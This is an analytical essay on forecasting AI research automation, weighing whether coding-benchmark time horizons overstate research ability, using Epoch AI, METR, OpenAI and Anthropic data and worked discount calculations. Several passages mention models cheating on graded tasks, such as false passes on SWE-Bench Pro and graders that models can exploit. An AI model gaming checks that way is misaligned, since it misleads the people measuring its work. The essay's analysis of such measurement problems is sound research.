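Suppose a model's time horizon is 10 hours on coding benchmarks and 1 hour on everyday research work. If both horizons double every seven months, the ratio between them stays at 10, and research work trails the benchmarks by about two years. If the benchmark horizon starts doubling every four months while the research horizon still doubles every seven, the benchmark trend has decoupled from research performance, and the ratio grows to 24 after a year and 59 after two.

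A large gap between benchmark and research performance at a single date is normal. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure beyond METR's own task set and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Evidence that the trends have separated therefore has to come from repeated measurements of both benchmark tasks and research work, starting before companies began to train heavily on graded tasks.

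### Three measures sped up and one did not

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capabilities for a change in the pace of progress. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, where models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

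Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so the team compared forecasts instead. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. The team also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve forecast best. The main conclusions held under all four ways it tried of choosing the data points, such as using only record-setting models.

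On three of the measures, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. It also couldn't isolate the cause of the faster improvement, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months.

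WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up. If so, the difference in trends is what we would expect from decoupling. But a program grades WeirdML too, so if training explains the difference, the cause is the format of the tasks rather than whether they can be checked.

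The evidence for this exception is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. If six models were spread over that year and ten over the next fifteen months, and their scores varied around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimated change in pace would have a standard error of about 4.3 points a year. An analyst would then miss a true doubling from 8 to 16 points a year more than half the time.

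The three measures that sped up are also less independent than they look, since all lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much, because companies have targeted these two and answers in them are easy to check automatically. It can't test this in its analysis because few benchmarks in other fields cover both 2023 and 2026 models.

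### Reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining

One explanation of the faster pace implies that it is temporary. When companies began training reasoning models, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of their computing, so they could increase it many times over at little cost. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning takes 1. Raising the 1 to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Raising it to 100 brings the total to 200, which is still affordable. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 1,100, which requires several times as many chips. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as computing in general.

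On this account, progress is unusually fast during the catch-up and then returns to its old pace from a higher level. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would end up about 11 times longer than if they had kept doubling every seven months, and the old trend would take another two years to reach that level. A forecaster who extended the fast trend for three more years after the catch-up ended would overestimate the horizon by a factor of 35.

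Epoch AI's two lines don't show whether the faster progress is a temporary catch-up or a lasting change, because a catch-up also looks like a steeper line until it ends. The time-horizon data show no slowdown up to February 2026. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August, which implies a doubling time of about five months. It then rose to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half months. Using only METR's private tasks for Opus 4.6 lengthens the second doubling time to about three and a half months, which is still shorter than the first.

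After that, the measurements are too imprecise to tell whether the faster pace continued. If time horizons had kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's level, the leading model would have reached 24 hours in June 2026. At the old seven-month pace, it would have reached 18 hours. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours that includes both projections.

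Time horizons at 80% success give some evidence of a slowdown. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon nearly doubled, from 6 hours 34 minutes to about 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 55 to 70 minutes. But two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and METR describes the long-run trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

### What OpenAI and Google report about their own research

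Company records of delegated work offer a different kind of trend, because researchers chose these tasks for their usefulness, not because a program could grade them. In OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for, and a task's difficulty is the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

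OpenAI's follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention. The last two rows of this table are rough calculations from those rates, using a logistic curve like METR's and the midpoint of each time band on a logarithmic scale.

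| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. Progress would look too fast if they had learned which jobs agents do well, and too slow if they had started handing over harder jobs of the same length.

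Success also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. Writing that code is ordinary engineering, so weak research judgement isn't all that holds agents back. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers interviewed for the post still criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

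Google is more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

### Gaps of 33 and 41 times

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these contradict the benchmark trends. At 80% success, he puts the horizons implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, basing the Google figure on the Gemini 4 Argon model card. He puts the horizons implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, at 111 and 114 times those internal horizons. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

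Naam divides a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on September 1 by the internal horizons, and gets ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gave 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI is plausible.

The evidence for the benchmark side of the comparison is weaker. If Naam used the same internal horizons throughout, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. That figure is converted from ECI scores, not measured by running the models on METR's tasks. The measured horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was 70 minutes, about six times the 12 minutes. Six is probably too low, because the models OpenAI's researchers used in October were newer, but much of the difference between 6 and 33 depends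 on the conversion.

The two sets of tasks also differ in ways that would produce a gap even if the benchmarks were perfectly accurate:

- **Human time.** METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, one of its two-hour tasks could take METR's contractors much longer.
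- **Clarity.** METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. A researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations that the agent never saw.
- **Success.** Both measures require the agent to work without help, but METR mostly uses automatic scoring and OpenAI uses a classifier's judgement of the outcome. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

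Impossible requests strongly affect the time horizon at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the data are missing, recalculating the October horizon from only the feasible tasks raises it from 16 minutes to 34. Naam answers this objection, among others, in an addendum.

These differences would make the gap grow only if they changed over time. Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate chosen. At a 50% success rate, the calculation from OpenAI's data gives a doubling time of about five months, between METR's old trend of seven months and its recent one of about four. Over the seven months from March to October, a benchmark horizon that doubled every four months would have pulled ahead by only 28%. At an 80% success rate, it would have pulled ahead by a factor of 2.6.

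The 80% figure is too sensitive to small errors to support a conclusion about growth, because it comes from extending a curve far below the shortest tasks in the two bands. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for March would have been 6 minutes instead of 13. The internal horizon would then have nearly tripled by October, almost matching the growth on the benchmarks. A fit to all of OpenAI's data, including the data on shorter tasks, would be more reliable.

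### What a doubling of the horizon is worth

Comparing trends by their doubling times assumes that each doubling is an equal step. In METR's logistic curve, doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success on a given task by

$$\Delta \operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta \ln 2,$$

where *β* is the steepness of the curve. The steepness differs between models. In OpenAI's March data, going from the shorter band to the longer one lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69. In October it lowered them by 0.46. Doubling the length of a task added less difficulty for the October agents, although the change in what researchers delegate may account for some of this.

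Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The shape of the time-horizon trend depends on how difficulty increases with task length. Suppose that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks requires new skills, whereas 16-hour tasks are mostly longer sequences of what eight-hour tasks already contain. A model whose ability improved at a constant rate would then take longer to go from one hour to two than from eight to 16, so its progress would seem to accelerate. If the longest tasks were disproportionately hard, its progress would seem to slow. An analyst needs the success rates on individual tasks, as well as the horizons, to tell which is true.

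Measuring progress in log-odds on a fixed type of task avoids some of this trouble. From March to October, OpenAI's agents gained 1.05 in log-odds on the shorter band of researchers' tasks and 1.28 on the longer one. For the benchmark, Opus 4.6's time horizons at 50% and 80% success imply a steepness of about 0.6. With that steepness, a horizon that doubles every four months produces a gain of about 0.7 over seven months. On this scale, the agents improved at least as fast on researchers' tasks as on the benchmark. Both this calculation and the one that shows the gap widening are crude.

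### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest case that research itself has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

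The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how fast it has grown since October 2025, compared with the earlier period:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

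METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

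METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. That weakens the one-off explanation but doesn't refute it, because reinforcement learning could take a growing share of training computing even if the total grows steadily. The catch-up might also have helped in late 2025 and then been replaced by gains from AI assistance without a slowdown.

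Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

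In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

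According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If AI supplied 80% of the extra growth in METR's main estimate, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above that range. The same calculation with METR's estimate for all developers gives 1.3, the top of the range. So Greenblatt's prediction looks too low for Anthropic but may have been about right for the industry.

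AECI is itself built from benchmarks, which makes it hard to use for judging whether benchmark scores have pulled away from research ability. METR considers the link between its estimate and broader real-world ability uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. AI assistance could also speed up benchmark progress in particular, because agents are good at writing code and environments are made of code. If agents let a company produce far more graded tasks, scores on similar tasks will rise faster, while research that is harder to grade may benefit less. METR's public evidence doesn't show how much of the acceleration came about this way.

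### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If METR's attribution is right, agents must be doing a great deal of useful research work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more training computing, so doubling overall progress through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

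$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}.$$

With the same computing, doubling or tripling the rate at which researchers find methods takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour figure to about ten times, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

A project cannot speed up tenfold if a fifth of its original hours still need a person working at the old pace. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Perhaps judgement takes up few of a researcher's hours, or one person now directs several projects at once. The acceleration, or AI's share of it, may also be smaller than METR thinks.

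Other estimates of researchers' output are lower. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagree with Kwa's note. If the square-root rule above is applied to coding and everything else, instead of labour and computing, eight times the code would multiply output by 2.8.

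By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% figure counts delegated tasks that an agent finished without help, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company's agents are better.

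OpenAI's data also provide an argument against METR's estimate. In the forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that use of coding agents at OpenAI has grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a company with models almost as good should show a similar effect. But the number of experiments depends on the supply of chips as well as on labour. Agents could also speed up progress in ways that a count of experiments doesn't measure, by helping researchers choose better experiments or avoid failed runs.

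A company could settle much of this by saving a random sample of the jobs its researchers delegated in March, with the files as they stood then, and giving the same jobs to each new model. Researchers would judge the results without knowing which model had produced them. Because the jobs would stay the same, changes in what people delegate could not affect the trend. The results would also give a transfer ratio from coding benchmarks to real research work, and if that ratio fell from one model to the next, benchmark scores would be pulling away from research performance.

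## How to discount a coding trend in a forecast

Until a company runs an experiment like that, forecasters have to start from coding trends and allow for progress that may not carry over to research. METR's November update offers a starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

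This example assumes that a model needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, before it can do the research a forecaster cares about. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 50, or log₂ 50 = 5.64 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the doublings take 20 months, so the undiscounted trend reaches 2,000 hours in July 2028. The size of every discount below is also an assumption.

### The ability and the threshold

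The forecaster first has to write down which research ability the forecast is about. In this example, the ability is carrying out a year-long research-engineering project after someone else has chosen the question and defined success. Choosing the question is a different ability, and a coding trend gives little evidence about it.

The success rate a forecast requires can matter as much as any discount. In his January note for METR, Kwa warns that a 50% horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work automated, because people need more time to repair failures on longer tasks. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about 3.3 doublings, or another year, to the forecast.

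There is also an argument for a lower threshold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that most year-long software projects are bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks. If agents could divide up the work as managers do, a model that consistently finished 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

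| Assumed target | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.0 | 4 |
| 333 hours (two months' work) | 3.1 | 11 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% success | 9.0 | 32 |

### Cleaning the score

Next, the forecaster removes false passes and leaked tasks, which can shorten a time horizon proportionally more than it lowers a pass rate. Suppose 16% of passes are false at every task length, the share the sealed SWE-Bench Pro runs implied for Opus 4.8. The model then truly succeeds half the time on tasks where its reported success rate is 59.5% (0.5/0.84). On a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.6, about that of Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the 50% time horizon from 40 hours to 21. That is nearly one doubling, or a little over three months of the trend.

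If the share of false passes is rising, the true horizon also grows more slowly than the reported one. The rest of the example assumes that the figures of 40 hours and 3.6 months have already been corrected for false passes.

### From a transfer ratio to a doubling time

The third step is to estimate a transfer ratio from fresh tests that companies haven't targeted. The ratio compares gains in log-odds, while the forecast counts doublings of the horizon, so the ratio needs converting. Each doubling on the targeted tasks adds *β* ln 2 in log-odds, where *β* is the steepness of the curve, and a transfer ratio of 0.6 means the fresh tasks gain 0.6 times as much. If difficulty rises equally steeply with task length on both sets, the horizon on the fresh tasks grows by 0.6 of a doubling.

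In that case, 40% of the growth is specific to the targeted tasks, so a doubling on the fresh tasks takes 3.6/0.6 = 6 months. The 5.64 doublings then take 34 months instead of 20, which moves the forecast to September 2029.

The steepness can change this result a lot. If *β* were 0.45 on the fresh tasks and 0.6 on the targeted ones, the same ratio of 0.6 would correspond to 0.8 of a doubling, and the total would be 25 months.

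The ratio of 0.6 is an assumption, but it lies within the range of 0.5 to 1.1 found for coding agents that were trained by reinforcement learning and tested as agents. A ratio of 0.5 gives a total of 41 months, and a ratio of 1.1 gives 18. The range comes from engineering tests, and judgement may improve more slowly. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises Redwood Research's post on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. According to the summary, models' taste and judgement are improving two to three times more slowly than their skill as agents. If the same arithmetic applied to judgement, the total would be 41 to 61 months.

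### Level or growth

A benchmark can also overstate the present horizon without overstating its growth. Suppose the true horizon on the research work is 5 hours instead of 40, an eightfold overstatement, but it doubles every 3.6 months just as the benchmark horizon does. Three extra doublings add 11 months, for a total of 31. Both discounts fit into one formula:

$$T = \frac{d}{r}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{L\,H^*}{H}\right),$$

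where *H* is the benchmark horizon, *H*\* is the target, *d* is the benchmark's doubling time, *L* is the factor by which the benchmark overstates the present level, and *r* is the share of growth that carries over.

A level discount adds the same number of months however distant the target is. A growth discount stretches the whole wait, so it matters more for distant targets:

| Target | No discount | Level overstated eightfold | 40% of growth specific | Both |
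|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 8 months | 19 months | 14 months | 32 months |
| 2,000 hours | 20 months | 31 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours | 32 months | 43 months | 54 months | 72 months |

A level discount is enough if the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the research horizon stays constant, but the forecast needs a growth discount if the ratio grows. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every five months, while the benchmark horizon doubled about every four. The internal figures are rough, but they suggest a large difference in level and a modest one in growth.

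Level errors can be very large without delaying a forecast by decades. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. If horizons grew equally fast in both, even a hundredfold gap would delay the example forecast by only two years. Other level errors make a forecast too late. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the date forward by one to two months.

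A growth discount applies to past growth as well as future growth. Suppose 40% of the past year's growth was specific to targeted tasks. The benchmark horizon doubled 3.33 times in that year, and 1.33 of those doublings did not carry over to research work. The present research horizon is therefore about 16 hours, and the total is 42 months. The 34-month figure is right only if the two horizons are equal today and start to separate now.

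### Carrying the uncertainty through

The table below uses three values for each discount, with assumed probabilities in brackets, because a single value would make the result look far more precise than it is.

| Share of growth that carries over | Level accurate (25%) | Overstated threefold (50%) | Overstated eightfold (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (25%) | 20 months | 26 months | 31 months |
| 60% (50%) | 34 months | 43 months | 52 months |
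| 40% (25%) | 51 months | 65 months | 78 months |

If the two discounts are independent, the median is 43 months (June 2030), with an 87.5% chance of a value from 26 to 65 months. But they probably aren't independent, because past growth specific to graded coding tasks would have led to an overstated level today. If the smallest discounts always occurred together, and the largest did too, the median would still be 43 months, but there would be a 25% chance of 20 months and a 25% chance of 78.

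The doubling time is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons* also put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace lasted one more year and then fell back to seven months per doubling, the undiscounted total would be 28 months instead of 20.

Growth could also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the undiscounted total would fall to about 16 months. The total with both discounts would fall from 52 months to about 36, because the gains add up over more doublings. A forecaster who applies a large discount but leaves out this speedup allows for error in only one direction.

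### A date to check the result

The forecast should include a date for checking it and a prediction that would differ if the discount were wrong. Suppose models now score 50% on a fixed, private set of untargeted tasks. With a steepness of 0.6, the score a year from now should be 80% if all the benchmark growth carries over, and 70% if 60% of it does. A pure level discount also predicts 80%, so the result helps distinguish a level discount from a growth discount. With 200 tasks, the 95% interval is about 6 points either way. After only six months, the predictions would be 67% and 60%, which are too close to distinguish reliably with 200 tasks.

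The AI Futures Project published such a check of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%. Even in the first version, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, so the estimate depended on how they combined the predictions.

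An overall grade can hide a failure on the measure that matters most. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the prediction. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the overall grade of 65%. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it, according to a reply from the scenario's side. A forecaster who had named research speed-up as the target in advance would have recorded a large miss at that point.

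### Other ways to allow for the gap

A forecaster could instead average several benchmarks, giving less weight to those that companies target more heavily. Suppose models gain 1.0 in log-odds on a heavily targeted benchmark, 0.7 on a second and 0.4 on one that nobody seems to have trained for. Equal weights give an average gain of 0.70, while weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, in that order, give 0.61. A weighted average uses more of the data than relying on one fresh test. But outsiders seldom know what a company trained on, and someone who picks the weights after seeing the gains can get almost any answer between 0.4 and 1.0.

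A common factor across many benchmarks, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, can be estimated without such guesses. A gain on one test out of fifty barely moves the factor, so it filters out quirks of single benchmarks well. It is less effective at filtering out training that raises most scores together. If general ability adds 0.6 to every benchmark and practice with repositories and terminals adds 0.4 to nearly all of them, the common factor will rise by close to 1.0. Adding more coding benchmarks would make that estimate look more secure without correcting it.

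Forecasting from direct tests of research would remove most of the need for a discount, but there are too few results so far. Suppose agents produced acceptable work on 3 of 20 projects one year and 7 of 20 the next. At that rate of improvement in log-odds, they would reach 80% in under two more years, but the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on a test of research taste. That test also used verifiable tasks, so it may not cover the judgement that is hardest to grade.

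Widening the range and leaving the median alone is appropriate if the benchmark is as likely to understate research ability as to overstate it. A forecaster who thinks the error mostly goes one way has to move the median. It is also hard to make one adjustment without the other. Halstead thought the group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He described this as allowing for unknown unknowns, which he thought should push the median later.

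### The AI Futures Project's changing model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version tied this milestone to METR's time horizon. Forecasters could account for a gap between benchmark scores and actual ability by requiring a longer horizon, but nobody knew how long it should be. Kwa calculates that changing a single parameter, how quickly successive doublings get easier, could move the milestone from 2028 to about 2050. A moderate discount for targeted training would change the forecast much less.

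The model's forecasts have also changed a lot within a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the group preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings.

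| Inputs | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |

The alternative inputs come from the evidence the group discussed. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues. These adjustments are in effect a growth discount. The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range from a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards.

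Uplift is closer to research speed than a benchmark score is, but most estimates of it rely on self-reports from staff. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

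The group's forecast changed again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

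They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's reported automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May makes the full model's date later. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and two depend largely on reports by the company or its staff. The calculation doesn't use a time horizon, but the 1.7 is based largely on an index of benchmarks, so a forecaster who thinks benchmarks overstate research ability would want to apply a discount here too. The discount should be smaller than for a coding benchmark alone, since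 METR also saw internal evidence.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Kwa in February, leaves out time horizons altogether and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in effective compute:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E]\big).$$

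*C* is the amount of computing, *S* is the efficiency of the software, and *E* is the level of effective compute (*C* times *S*) at which half the tasks are automated. The parameter *v* sets how quickly better models lead to more automation. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
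| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share in research output, relative to computing | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing | 0.8–1 |
| Rate at which software improvements get harder, *β* (not the steepness above) | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Most of the gap between coding benchmarks and research is captured by 1/*v*, which measures how much effective compute must grow to automate more tasks. If efficiency grows 5 times a year and computing power 2.6 times, effective compute grows 13 times a year. At that constant rate, starting from 37.5% of tasks automated in January 2026, reaching 99% would take about 3 years with 1/*v* at 1.5, 5.7 years at 2.85, and 8.4 years at 4.2. The full model, which also includes acceleration and diminishing returns,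 gives a median date in 2032. Kwa suggests estimating *v* from repeated uplift studies, from a list of what companies automate each year, or from time horizons corrected for the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative. Full automation is never reached, and automated tasks cannot make up for the slow ones, so automating a share *f* of tasks speeds up labour by 1/(1 − *f*). But the model assumes that early research taste is continuous with the planning involved in coding, and it leaves out later research taste. Someone who believes judgement will lag far behind engineering would have to add a further delay.

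Kwa's January note doesn't recommend a single discount. The original trend, which the note defends, had the horizon reaching 167 hours, a month of work, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027. The original trend would therefore have been too slow, even though many of Kwa's caveats are about ways benchmarks can make models look too capable.

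### The case against a large discount

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show that leaning towards caution can lead to large errors. In mid-January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra wrote that her January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

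The November figure of about 40 hours lies between the two forecasts. At the same pace of growth, it would reach about 52 hours by the end of December, which is above the 80th percentile of the January forecast and about half the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and long horizons are hard to measure. Cotra's January error was also in forecasting the benchmark trend, so it doesn't show how much of that trend carries over to research. But the error is a good reason to apply the discount to the latest trend, without lowering the trend first.

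Companies could also start training on research tasks, which would make a transfer ratio estimated from older models out of date. Suppose they do so in a year, and the share of growth that carries over rises from 60% to 90%. The horizon on research work would double twice in the first year and then every four months, shortening the forecast from 34 months to 27. This is a serious objection to using one growth discount for many years. It is stronger if companies can build research graders that models can't exploit, and if results arrive quickly. Once companies train on a research test, a gain on it is no longer evidence of transfer, so forecasters will need a new test.

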